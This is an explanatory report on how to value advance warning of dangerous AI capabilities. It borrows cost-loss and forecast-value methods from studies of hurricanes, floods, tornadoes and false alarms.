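# How much is advance warning of dangerous AI capabilities worth?

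## How the value of a warning is calculated

Advance warning of a dangerous AI capability is evidence, before any harm occurs, that AI systems can do or will soon be able to do something that would enable serious harm. The usual examples are helping a person make a biological weapon and breaking into protected computer networks. Developers and governments want such warnings because they provide time to respond. A developer can delay a model's release or add safeguards that make the capability harder to misuse, such as refusals and limits on access. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them.

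The warnings come mainly from forecasts and tests. A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic prediction of when AI systems will be able to do a given thing, such as a 40 percent chance that by the end of next year some model can break into a company's network without human help. A dangerous-capability evaluation, or capability test, checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. Google DeepMind (2024) made such tests part of its safety policy under the name "early warning evaluations". The company works out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in causing severe harm, and plans to test its models often enough to have notice before one reaches that level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach the dangerous level. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*,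 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that a coordinator in the US government collect reports of worrying capabilities and pass them to agencies able to prepare defences.

There are few past AI cases from which to estimate the value of advance warning. Meteorologists, hydrologists and economists have studied the value of warnings about rain, frost and floods for about a century, and their method of calculation does not depend on the type of hazard.

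### Information and action

A warning that nobody uses has no value, however accurate it is. *The Economic Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Letson, Lazo and Sutter, 2006) states that weather information has economic value only through its actual or potential effect on what people do.

*The value of information* (Macauley 2006) gives a textbook case. A farmer has a crop worth $50,000. Harvesting it all today costs $10,000. Harvesting half today and half tomorrow costs $5,000, but heavy rain tomorrow would ruin the half still in the field. The farmer clears $40,000 if he finishes today, whatever the weather. If he splits the harvest, he clears $45,000 if tomorrow is dry and $22,500 if it rains heavily.

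If he puts the chance of heavy rain at 22 percent, the two plans pay the same on average. A perfectly reliable forecast would be worth almost $3,900 to him, because most of the time it would let him take the cheaper harvest safely. If he puts the chance at 5 percent, he will wait unless someone tells him otherwise, and the same forecast is worth $875. If he is already certain about the weather, the forecast is worth nothing to him, even if he is wrong.

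Macauley lists two other situations in which information has no value: when a wrong decision is no worse than the right one, and when there is no action to take. She uses the second to explain why better storm forecasts would do little for many people in developing countries. An AI developer is in much the same position as the farmer with his mind made up if it will release its model on the planned date whatever the tests show.

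Estimates in this literature are often lower than people expect. Macauley quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the studies he knew put the value of perfect information at around one percent of the value of output. Those studies covered things like wheat, cotton and energy, where people can recover from a bad year. The figure is therefore a reason not to assume that warnings must be worth a great deal, but only a limited guide to the value of warnings about catastrophes.

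### When to act on an uncertain warning

Real forecasts are imperfect, and the farmer's case illustrates the terms used to assess them. His protective action, the step he takes because of a warning, is harvesting everything today. Lead time, or notice, is the time between a usable warning and the harm. A forecast that arrives after the pickers have gone home gives him no lead time. A hit is a warning that comes in time and is followed by rain. A miss is rain with no warning in time, even if a correct forecast arrives later. A false alarm is a warning followed by no rain, or by too little to have justified the early harvest.

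Suppose now that the forecaster can offer only a probability, p. Acting costs the farmer a certain amount, C. Here that is $5,000, the extra expense of finishing today. If he does not act and the rain comes, he loses L, here the $22,500 gap between a dry tomorrow and a wet one. His average loss from not acting is therefore p × L, and he does better to act whenever

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

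For the farmer C / L is 22 percent, the same break-even point as before. If acting would prevent only part of the loss, L in this rule is the preventable part. The preventable loss divided by the cost of acting is the loss-to-cost ratio, r, and the rule then reads: act when p is greater than 1/r. The farmer's r is 4.5. (Meteorologists usually quote the inverse and call it the cost-loss ratio.)

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to a 1922 article on weather warnings by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. The model is still used daily. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rainfall up to six hours ahead, scores its forecasts by weighing costs and losses in the same way.

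Under this rule, it is often worth acting even when the probability is low. Richardson collects estimates of C / L from earlier studies: 0.03 for raisin growers drying their fruit, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.125 for authorities deciding whether to grit winter roads. At a ratio of 0.125, authorities should grit the roads whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. A user who especially fears a large loss should act at even lower probabilities.

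The alert threshold, the level of probability or evidence at which someone issues a warning, can be low, and a low threshold produces many false alarms even when the forecaster has done everything right. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, illustrate this with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers leave their work for an hour, at $10 each, they lose $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, and as many as nine in ten of his cries could be false without his having made a mistake.

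### A formula for the yearly value

The rule covers a single decision. To value a warning system, the same reasoning has to run over a whole year of alerts, including the bad ones. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, do this for floods by comparing the yearly loss without warnings with the yearly loss when an imperfect system is in place. In slightly different notation, and with one added term, their comparison becomes

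**V = a × [q × h × s(T) × L − k × C]**

where V is the value of the warnings in dollars per year.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Yearly chance of the harmful event | 0.1 |
| h | Share of events for which a warning comes in time | 0.8 |
| s(T) | Share of the loss that people avert with lead time T | 0.3 |
| L | Loss if nobody acts | $1 billion |
| k | Alerts per year, true and false together | 0.3 |
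| C | Cost of acting once | $20 million |
| a | Chance that people act on an alert | 1 or 0.5 |

With no warnings, the average yearly loss is q × L. Warnings come in time for a share h of the events, and in those cases people avert a share s(T) of the loss, so the average yearly saving is q × h × s(T) × L. The cost of responding is subtracted from this. People pay C each time they respond to an alert, whether or not the event follows, for a yearly average of k × C. The added term, a, adapts the compliance rate that Roulston and Smith put into the cost-loss model. It multiplies both the saving and the cost because people who ignore an alert save nothing and spend nothing. The expense of running the system (sensors, forecasters, testing staff) is subtracted separately because it must be paid even if people ignore the alerts.

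In the example, the yearly saving is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $1 billion, or $24 million. The precautions cost 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. The warnings are worth $18 million a year if people always heed them and $9 million if they heed half of them.

Of the 0.3 alerts a year, only 0.08 precede a real event, so nearly three in four are false alarms. The system is still well worth having, because each response costs $20 million and prevents $300 million of loss when the event occurs, so r is 15. Alerts pay for themselves as long as more than one in 15 is true. If the notice became so short that people could avert only 7.5 percent of the loss instead of 30 percent, V would fall to zero even if the forecasts were just as accurate.

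If the event is rarer, with q at one in a thousand, and the rate of false alarms stays the same, the saving drops to $240,000 a year while the precautions still cost about $4.4 million. V is then negative unless the loss is much larger, above roughly $18 billion. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, proves more generally that as events become rarer, the average loss depends less on how many of them the forecaster catches and more on the false alarms.

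V is an average, but people may care more about the worst outcomes. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that has a one-in-30 chance of occurring each day, where acting costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should accept false alarms on 8 percent of harmless days to minimise the average loss, but on 23 percent to limit extreme losses. A government that mainly wants to avoid catastrophe can reasonably accept more false alarms than V alone would justify.

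### Terms that move together

The terms should not be changed one at a time, because lead time affects several of them. More lead time raises s(T), since people can do more with a day than with an hour. But earlier forecasts also produce more misses and false alarms, so h tends to fall and k to rise. In Verkade and Werner's case study, warning earlier did not always reduce flood losses. The best lead time depended on how uncertain the forecasts were and how much it cost to respond.

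The chance that people act, a, may depend on the false alarms they have already experienced. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that compliance rises with the alert threshold. In their simplest version, with a very cheap protective action, the best threshold is about 58 percent, whereas the ordinary rule would put it near zero. The UK Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60 percent, for its early warnings of severe weather. However, Roulston and Smith had no measurements to support their compliance curve. When they made strong forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5 percent.

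Data on s(T) exist for English floods. Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao (2006), in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, surveyed people whose homes had flooded and asked what they had managed to save. Movable belongings made up only about 21 percent of the total potential damage, so s(T) cannot exceed 0.21 for this kind of action. Households with less than eight hours' notice saved 55 percent of the belongings at risk, and those with longer notice saved 71 percent, so s(T) was about 0.12 with short notice and 0.15 with long. Because only 38 percent of households had received any warning, the overall reduction in damage was between 4 and 6 percent, and warning more households would have prevented far more damage than giving the same households more notice.

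### The warning and the action

The same survey shows how easily the value of a warning can be overstated. Warned households saved belongings worth £2,373 on average, while unwarned households saved £1,552 because they could see the water rising or had been through a flood before. Protective action was therefore worth £2,373 to a warned household, but the warning added only the difference, £821. Tunstall and colleagues note that one could argue for counting only this difference as the benefit. The £821 is a rough estimate, since warned and unwarned households may have differed in other respects, and the factors the researchers measured explained only 12 to 13 percent of the variation in the value of belongings saved.

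In the formula, s(T) should include only the loss that people avert because of the warning, not what they would have averted anyway. Using a figure like £2,373 where one like £821 belongs makes the yearly saving, q × h × s(T) × L, almost three times too high. The error in V is proportionally larger because k × C stays the same. In the worked example, V would be about $63 million instead of $18 million.

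Sometimes a warning system should be compared with taking precautions all the time. Suppose that in the worked example a single $20 million action protected everyone for a full year. Paying for it every year, without any warnings, would avert 30 percent of the loss whenever the event came. That policy is worth $10 million a year, so a warning system worth $18 million adds only $8 million. Richardson's measure of forecast value compares the forecast with the cheaper of always acting and never acting. Verkade and Werner leave out the option of always acting, because floods are rare and the response expensive. Leaving it out is harder to justify for AI, where some precautions can be permanent. Companies can always screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, so an evaluation that prompts them to start adds value only if they would otherwise have started later or not at all.

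### Where the numbers come from

No single hazard provides evidence for every term. Research on hurricanes estimates what better forecasts save, which helps estimate s(T) and L. Tornado warnings come minutes ahead and are often false, so they provide evidence on short lead times and on whether false alarms lower a. Tsunami evacuations show the size of k × C when people flee waves that may not arrive. Earthquake alerts depend on the choice of threshold, which trades h against k, and seismologists have their own formula for the resulting reduction in cost. Epidemics provide evidence on s(T) when notice is measured in weeks. For AI, the track record of capability forecasts and tests helps estimate h and T. Work on biological misuse informs estimates of q, L and how much of the loss safeguards could avert. The hacking and cryptography findings of 2026 provide evidence on s(T) through what defenders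 did with the notice they had, and the ways developers and governments come to disregard warnings provide evidence on a. The least well-supported number for AI is q, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long river records that hydrologists use to estimate the yearly chance of a flood.

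## Hurricanes: what better forecasts have saved

A hurricane is a rotating tropical storm with sustained winds of at least 33 metres per second (m/s), or 74 miles per hour. The US National Hurricane Center follows each storm for days before it reaches land and issues a new forecast every six hours, so officials usually know a hurricane is coming. They are less sure where it will land and how strong it will be. Hurricanes therefore provide good evidence on the value of more accurate warnings, but much weaker evidence on the value of earlier ones.

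The most detailed estimate comes from *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024, revised February 2026), which covers all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each storm, the two economists reconstructed the official forecasts for every county one, two and three days before landfall. To express its uncertainty, the Hurricane Center adds 1,000 different sets of errors to its best guess, drawn from its own record over the previous five years. Molina and Rudik turned each of the 1,000 resulting predictions into a map of wind speeds. This gave them an average forecast for every county and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the predictions spread.

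They matched the forecasts with federal spending and with the damage in each county, including deaths, which they valued at $9.39 million each. That figure is the value of a statistical life, the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death.

### What errors cost

Officials act on the forecasts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives a county forecast to get hurricane-force winds about $36 million more for protective work than a county expecting weaker winds, or over $300 more per resident. The money pays for measures such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators. A county forecast to get winds of 20–25 m/s, a weak tropical storm, receives only about $4 million more than one forecast to get almost no wind.

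FEMA does not record when the work took place, so some of this money may have paid for rescues after the storm struck. Molina and Rudik adjusted for the actual strength of the winds, which should remove most of that spending, and the result did not change.

They then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecasts. Where the forecast wind speed was about 10 m/s too low, damage was about $220 million higher per county than with an accurate forecast, which is about 15 percent of a county's yearly economic output. Federal recovery spending was $20 million higher. An error that large can misplace a storm by up to two categories on the five-category scale of hurricane strength. An underestimate of 4–6 m/s added $47 million in damage. The 10 m/s error was a little less than twice as large, but it added more than four times as much damage.

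Because the counties had similar weather, the most likely explanation is that people with the low forecast prepared less. But storms that turn out stronger than forecast may also be worse in ways that wind and rainfall figures don't measure. Hurricane Katrina, for example, strengthened more than forecasters expected just before landfall in 2005, and it also pushed a surge of seawater ashore. Molina and Rudik had no data on storm surges, but when they repeated the analysis with much finer adjustments for wind and rain, for whether a county was on the coast and for which side of the storm it was on, the results were almost identical.

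Overestimates slightly reduced damage, but Molina and Rudik warn against concluding that forecasters should exaggerate. They did not measure the money spent on unneeded protection, and repeated false alarms may erode trust. Other researchers have looked for this effect in tornado casualties.

### Valuing a forecast without seeing the preparations

Adding up the cost of forecast errors directly would require a record of everything that households, firms and governments did to prepare for each storm, which nobody has. Molina and Rudik avoid needing one by reasoning about how a sensible decision-maker behaves.

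The decision-maker sees the forecast and chooses the level of protection that minimizes the expected total cost of protection and damage. At that level, one more dollar of protection prevents exactly one dollar of expected damage. If forecasts then become slightly more accurate, the decision-maker will adjust spending a little, but the change in spending and the resulting change in expected damage cancel out (economists call this the envelope theorem). That leaves the direct effect of smaller forecast errors on damage, and there are records of damage.

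To see how errors translate into a value, suppose that an error of size e adds β × e² to a county's losses. Over many storms the overestimates and underestimates cancel, but their squares do not. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, the average of e² is σ², and the average extra loss is β × σ². Reducing σ slightly lowers that loss at a rate of

**2 × σ × β.**

Molina and Rudik prove that the same expression holds when losses do not follow an exact square law, as long as the errors have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They estimate β by regressing losses on squared error, which gives the average rise in a county's losses per unit of squared error, after adjusting for the weather it actually had and for lasting differences between counties.

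For counties that experienced hurricane-force winds, β is about $5.5 million and σ averages 1.4 m/s. A more accurate forecast is therefore worth 2 × 1.4 × $5.5 million, or roughly $15 million per county per hurricane for each m/s reduction in σ. In a typical year, forecasters reduce σ by about 0.046 m/s, which saves over $500,000 in each of these counties. In counties with weaker winds, the value is indistinguishable from zero.

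The method depends on the decision-maker preparing sensibly and knowing how accurate the forecasts are. If counties habitually prepare too little, an extra dollar of protection prevents more than a dollar of damage, so the added spending and the avoided damage no longer cancel. For the same forecast wind speed, FEMA spends more where the forecast is more certain, which suggests that officials pay attention to accuracy.

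### Two billion dollars or five

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 killed at least 5,200 people and caused $229 billion in damage. In response, Congress had the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Hurricane Center's parent agency, set up a project in 2007 to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4 percent a year before the project and have shrunk by about 3 percent a year since.

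Molina and Rudik estimated what the 26 hurricanes after 2007 would have cost if the slower trend had continued. They conclude that the faster improvement cut total costs, including the cost of protection, by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. A later version of their paper gives a 23 percent cut and the same dollar figure.

The average saving of $2 billion per hurricane is about eight times the $250 million that the project spent between 2009 and 2019, although the project may not deserve credit for the whole change in trend. The $2 billion estimate relies on a model of what would have happened had people acted differently, and it compares good forecasts with somewhat worse ones. Having any hurricane warning at all is presumably worth much more.

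The study may also count some damage twice. The damage database records the month of each loss, and four pairs of hurricanes that struck in the same month have identical damage totals in the study's summary of storms. Gustav and Ike, which both arrived in September 2008, are each listed with $21.26 billion. If the same losses are listed under both storms in each pair, the study's total of $377 billion for all 31 hurricanes is about $40 billion too high. This should affect the percentages less than the dollar amounts.

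Many people still quote $5 billion per hurricane instead of $2 billion, a figure from earlier versions of the same paper. In the December 2023 version, Molina and Rudik analysed only 18 of the 29 hurricanes between 2005 and 2020. NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024) explains that they chose storms that reached Category 3 or caused at least $20 billion in damage. The average saving is naturally higher for the most destructive storms than for all storms, though the percentage saved was 19 in both cases. By July 2025 Molina and Rudik had added the weaker hurricanes, and the average fell to $2 billion. The estimated damage from underestimating wind speed by 10 m/s also fell, from $500 million per county to $220 million, at least partly because errors cost less in weaker storms.

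The old $5 billion figure has also been misreported. Marketplace's *Better hurricane forecasts are preventing damage and saving money, study says* (2024) gave it as the total saving over 20 years, but in the study it was the saving from a single storm. Skeptical Science correctly applied it to major hurricanes. WLRN's *Hurricane forecasts have improved dramatically, but federal cuts threaten to stretch NOAA* (2026) uses the newer $2 billion figure.

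### Track forecasts and what households would pay

Molina and Rudik estimate the value of wind speed forecasts. Older work does the same for forecasts of a storm's track, the path its centre will follow. Martinez (2020), in *Forecast Accuracy Matters for Hurricane Damages*, used machine learning to identify the factors that best explain the damage from hurricanes that had struck the United States since 1955. One of them was the error in the predicted landfall location.

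In an earlier draft, Martinez used forecasts made 12 hours ahead and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the landfall error was associated with up to $3,000 more damage per affected household. He estimates that improvements in accuracy since 1970 have prevented about $82 billion of damage, and that the net benefit is between $30 billion and $71 billion after subtracting federal spending on hurricane operations and research.

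Surveys give a much lower estimate. Researchers have asked households in hurricane-prone areas what they would pay for recent forecast improvements, and the answers add up to about $300 million a year.

| Forecast improvement | How researchers valued it | Estimate | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 1–3 days ahead, since 2007 | Losses compared with forecast errors, by county | $2 billion per hurricane, 26 hurricanes | $3.5 billion |
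| Landfall location, 12 hours ahead, since 1970 | Losses compared with forecast errors, by storm | $82 billion in total | $1.8 billion |
| Recent improvements generally | Surveys of willingness to pay | $300 million a year | $0.3 billion |

The wind and track estimates overlap, so adding them would count some of the same savings twice. A storm that lands 100 miles from the predicted spot brings strong winds to counties that expected weak ones, so a track error is also an error in local wind speed. Martinez used one damage total per storm, so his landfall error probably includes some of those wind errors. Molina and Rudik used county data and found no clear relationship between track errors and damage, but their wind forecasts already include the effect of the track. The periods also differ, since track forecasts had been improving gradually for decades while wind forecasts improved sharply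 only after 2007.

The surveys and the damage studies differ by a factor of six or more. Part of the gap arises because a household has little reason to offer money for preventing damage that its insurer would cover, or damage to roads and public buildings that federal taxpayers would pay to repair. Respondents may also not realise how much forecast errors cost them. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what households think forecasts are worth to them than of what forecasts save the country.

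Better forecasts could also raise damage over the long run. Letson and colleagues argue that good warnings make people feel safer living on the coast, so more of them build there. In the formula for a warning's value, L would then grow as forecasts improved. Martinez replies that the simple correlations offered as evidence for this mix the effect of forecasts with the effects of decades of economic growth and technological change. His own estimate covers only what people do in the last hours before a storm, so it does not settle the question.

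### Accuracy and lead time

Neither damage study measures the value of an extra day's notice. Martinez kept the lead time fixed at 12 hours, and Molina and Rudik averaged the forecasts for one, two and three days ahead. But greater accuracy also gives people more notice, because forecasts become good enough to act on earlier.

According to Marketplace, forecasters thirty years ago could predict a hurricane's point of landfall three days ahead to within about 250 miles, and they have since cut the average error by more than half. Few officials would try to protect hundreds of miles of coast based on a forecast as imprecise as the older ones.

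Suppose a town needs to evacuate if a hurricane comes ashore within 50 miles of it, and the forecast track runs straight towards it. If the coast is straight and the forecast errors are normally distributed, the chance of a landfall that close is about 13 percent when the average error is 250 miles, and about 25 percent when it is 125 miles.

If the loss that an evacuation would prevent is five times its cost, so that r is 5, the town should evacuate once the chance exceeds 20 percent. With today's error it can act three days ahead, but with the older error it would have had to wait until the storm came closer and the forecast improved. If the error shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, the chance would have passed 20 percent only about 45 hours before landfall with the older error, compared with about 90 hours with half that error. The usable lead time doubles even if the Hurricane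 Center issues its first forecast at the same moment in both cases.

Officials may have little use for some of that extra time. Only about 10 percent of federal emergency or disaster declarations for these hurricanes came more than three days before landfall, according to Molina and Rudik. Officials need days to build a temporary levee but can send a generator to a hospital in less time. Track forecasts are still improving, and in the 2024 season they set accuracy records for every interval from 12 to 120 hours, according to a preliminary NOAA review quoted in Energy Central's *Enhanced hurricane forecasting*.

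### The cost of waiting

The rule of acting whenever p exceeds 1/r compares acting now with never acting. An official facing a hurricane can also wait for the next forecast, which is sometimes the best choice even when p already exceeds 1/r.

Suppose that evacuating the town costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the hurricane struck. Three days ahead, the chance of a strike is 25 percent, so never evacuating would cost $25 million on average, $5 million more than evacuating now. Suppose also that by tomorrow there is a 60 percent chance that the forecast will shift away and the risk will fall to 5 percent, and a 40 percent chance that the risk will rise to 55 percent. Officials who wait will evacuate only if the risk rises. On average, they will spend $8 million on evacuation and lose $3 million to storms that strike after the forecast has shifted away. If an evacuation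 tomorrow protects people as well as one today, waiting saves an average of $9 million compared with evacuating now.

A later evacuation may not protect people as well, because roads fill up and hospital patients take a long time to move. In this example, waiting is still better unless the delay reduces the benefit of the evacuation by more than about 41 percent. A small town that can empty in a few hours should probably wait, while a large city that needs two days may have to act on the earlier, less reliable forecast. More accurate three-day forecasts help the city more than the town, because the city cannot use the better forecasts that come later.

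Sneh Gulati, a statistician at Florida International University, and Buck Sampson, a former Navy meteorologist, have estimated the cost of both kinds of mistake. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), their model includes the cost of evacuations, the cost of injuries (an average of $133,066 each) and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. They applied it to military bases, where preparations range from securing buildings to evacuating staff and moving ships and aircraft. Compared with a forecast that has no skill, a skilled one saved about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones, so its value depends greatly on what there is to move. These amounts are for the forecast as a whole and do not give the cost of one day's delay.

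### Does a day's notice cut damage by 30 percent?

The hurricane studies do not support the claim, often repeated by advocates of early warning systems, that 24 hours' warning of a hazard cuts the damage by 30 percent. Molina and Rudik's similar-looking figure of 19 percent is the saving from more accurate forecasts at unchanged lead times. The 30 percent claim is also incomplete as a general rule, because it does not specify the hazard, the kind of property, or how much people would have saved without the warning.

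Floods offer a more direct test. The curve s(T) in the formula plots the share of damage avoided against hours of warning. It has to flatten eventually, because more notice does not help once people have moved everything they can.

The English flood survey by Tunstall and colleagues gives two rough points on such a curve, a 12 percent reduction in damage with less than eight hours' notice and a 15 percent reduction with more. Movable belongings made up only 21 percent of the damage, so a family that can only carry its possessions upstairs cannot achieve a 30 percent reduction. A reduction that large is more plausible where people can shield the building itself or move much of the value away. A navy, for example, can save most of the value of its ships by getting them out of port in time.

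If one counts only what warned households saved beyond what unwarned ones did, s(T) drops to roughly 5 percent.

These differences can decide whether a warning system is worth having. In the worked example with a potential loss of $1 billion, s(T) was 30 percent and the warnings were worth $18 million a year. At 15 percent they would be worth $6 million. At 5 percent, responding to the alerts would cost $2 million a year more than it saved.

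## Tornadoes: minutes of notice and the cost of false alarms

Forecasters can follow a hurricane for days, but they usually have only minutes to warn people about a tornado. When radar or a witness indicates that a tornado is forming, the US National Weather Service warns everyone in the area to take shelter immediately. People can do little to protect their property in that time, so almost all the benefit of a warning comes from preventing deaths and injuries.

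Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues (2025) report in *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* that 69 percent of tornado warnings are now false alarms.

### The first fifteen minutes

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated how casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2002 varied with the amount of notice, after adjusting for other characteristics of each tornado. Warnings cut injuries by over 40 percent at some lead times, and by about 32 percent on average, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. Deaths fell as notice increased to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer notice killed more people than similar ones with no warning.

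The adjustments are necessary because raw counts can mislead. Simmons and Sutter (2011) note in *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* that tornadoes killed 248 people in the six years before the Weather Service began installing Doppler radars and 424 in the six years after it finished. But when they compared individual tornadoes, they found that the radars had reduced casualties.

Even with adjustments, the result for long lead times is weak. Only about 300 of the more than 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and the apparent harm from notice longer than 15 minutes depends on five of those. Simmons told Live Science that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they nearly always come with more notice. Consistent with this explanation, forecasters warned of 67 percent of the weakest tornadoes and all 19 of the strongest between 1998 and 2017 (Cho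 and Kurdzo, 2019, *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*). Long notice may therefore be a sign of a dangerous storm rather than a cause of deaths. Adjusting for strength may not remove the whole difference, because the standard scale has only six levels.

Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain re-examined the question in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, using records up to 2023. Since October 2007, 2.2 percent of tornadoes with a warning have killed someone, compared with 0.8 percent of those without one, presumably because strong tornadoes are easier to detect. The paper found no significant relationship between length of notice and the chance of a death among tornadoes with a warning. That comparison did not adjust for tornado strength, so it could have hidden a modest benefit from longer notice.

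### When more time helps

The extra minutes may in fact do little good. A family can reach a basement or an interior room in a minute or two, and once there they gain nothing from another 20 minutes. Simmons pointed out that the most severe tornadoes destroy ordinary houses, so people without a reinforced room are likely to be hurt whether they had two minutes' notice or an hour's. With longer notice, people may also try to drive away, although a car is more dangerous than a house. Black and Ashley (2011) mention that people may conclude the warning was a false alarm if no tornado appears soon after it.

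A survey supports the concern about driving. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked people in tornado-prone states what they would do if a warning came while they were at home in the evening. Among those who answered online, 54 percent said they would shelter at home after a standard warning, but only 32 percent would with 40 minutes' notice. The share who would try to drive out of the tornado's path rose from 7 to 17 percent.

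Leaving for a sturdier building can be the right decision for people in mobile homes, which offer little protection. According to figures that Ugarov takes from Simmons and Sutter, a tornado kills about 0.85 percent of the mobile-home residents in its path, compared with 0.09 percent of people in permanent homes. Yet only about 30 percent of mobile-home residents leave when they receive a warning. An extra half hour of warning could be worth a great deal to them and almost nothing to a family with a basement.

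As with floods, more notice stops helping once people have done everything they can. Likewise, if an AI developer can add its planned safeguards in two weeks, a third month of notice is worth little unless the developer has something else to do with it.

Congress has nevertheless set a goal of predicting tornadoes an hour ahead, and the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) has developed a forecasting system that can sometimes give two hours' notice. In March 2025, forecasters using it alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) says the alert may have saved dozens of lives, but doesn't estimate what would have happened with less notice. Emergency services can probably use two hours better than most households can, since they have crews to position and vulnerable people to move.

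### Do false alarms cause casualties?

The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, differs across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used data from 1986 to 2004 to test whether otherwise similar tornadoes do more harm where the ratio is higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the gap between an average area and one in the top sixth, went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The result held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

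False alarms may cause deaths by making people slower to take shelter the next time, but the study did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and its higher estimates look too large for this to be the only cause. Suppose, as Ugarov does, that warnings reach 70 percent of tornadoes and cut casualties by 35 percent when they do. If everyone then ignored every warning, casualties would rise by about 32 percent. If one standard deviation of extra false alarms raised deaths by 29 percent, it would cancel nearly the whole benefit of the warning system, and even a 12 percent rise would cancel more than a third of it. Either warnings do more good than these figures imply, or areas with many false alarms differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

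If forecasters issue warnings on weaker evidence, they catch more tornadoes and can give more notice, which should reduce casualties. But they also issue more false alarms, which should increase casualties. Simmons and Sutter found that the two effects were about equal in size, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by issuing warnings on either weaker or stronger evidence.

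One would expect this if forecasters had already found roughly the right alert threshold for limiting casualties. Counting the time people lose by sheltering, as well as casualties, favours having fewer false alarms.

After a disastrous series of tornadoes in 2011, the Weather Service came under pressure to reduce false alarms, and its forecasters began to wait for stronger evidence before issuing warnings. The share of tornadoes that struck without a warning rose from 34 percent in 2007–2011 to 47 percent in 2012–2023, according to Chatwin and colleagues, and lead times became shorter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes these changes to the higher threshold for warnings, not a loss of skill.

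Even so, the share of these unwarned tornadoes that killed someone fell from about 1.2 to 0.8 percent. This is only weak evidence that the change was harmless, because the earlier period includes the exceptionally deadly 2011 season.

### What people believe and what they do

Surveys test more directly whether false alarms make people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and concluded in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that fears of complacency may be overblown. On average, people estimated that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, while the actual average for their counties was about 87 percent. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual local ratio.

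The actual ratio also did not predict whether people reported taking action after a past warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow the instructions, while 38 percent said they would be more likely to second-guess the warnings.

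Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, reached a different conclusion about behaviour, finding that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter. They telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by almost 40 percent. As in the southeastern surveys, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were.

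False alarms could change people's behaviour without changing their estimate of how often false alarms occur, partly because people mean different things by the term. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define it, 41 percent described an event that did not happen as predicted, 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and 7 percent described a malfunction or a test of the sirens. Someone who thinks only of malfunctions will report few false alarms even after many warnings with no tornado.

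The two survey projects also differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results on behaviour:

- **Number of places.** Trainor and colleagues interviewed hundreds of people, but in only 17 counties. Their result therefore depends on differences between 17 places, which may have differed in other ways too.
- **Precision of the ratio.** The southeastern counties had an average of only about 13 warnings each over five years. With so few warnings, chance alone would make the county ratios vary by nearly ten percentage points, which makes a real effect harder to detect. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.
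- **Memory.** Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent event. Lim and colleagues asked about a past warning that could have been much older, and some of their questions were hypothetical.

Casualty records, by contrast, depend on the few people in a tornado's path and how quickly they act. Ugarov cites studies in which only about 30 percent of people in warned counties responded, compared with 70 to 90 percent of those in a tornado's path. In one outbreak, most people began to shelter only when the tornado was a minute or two away. If false alarms make people wait until they can see the danger, more of them will be hurt, even though they may still truthfully tell an interviewer that they took shelter.

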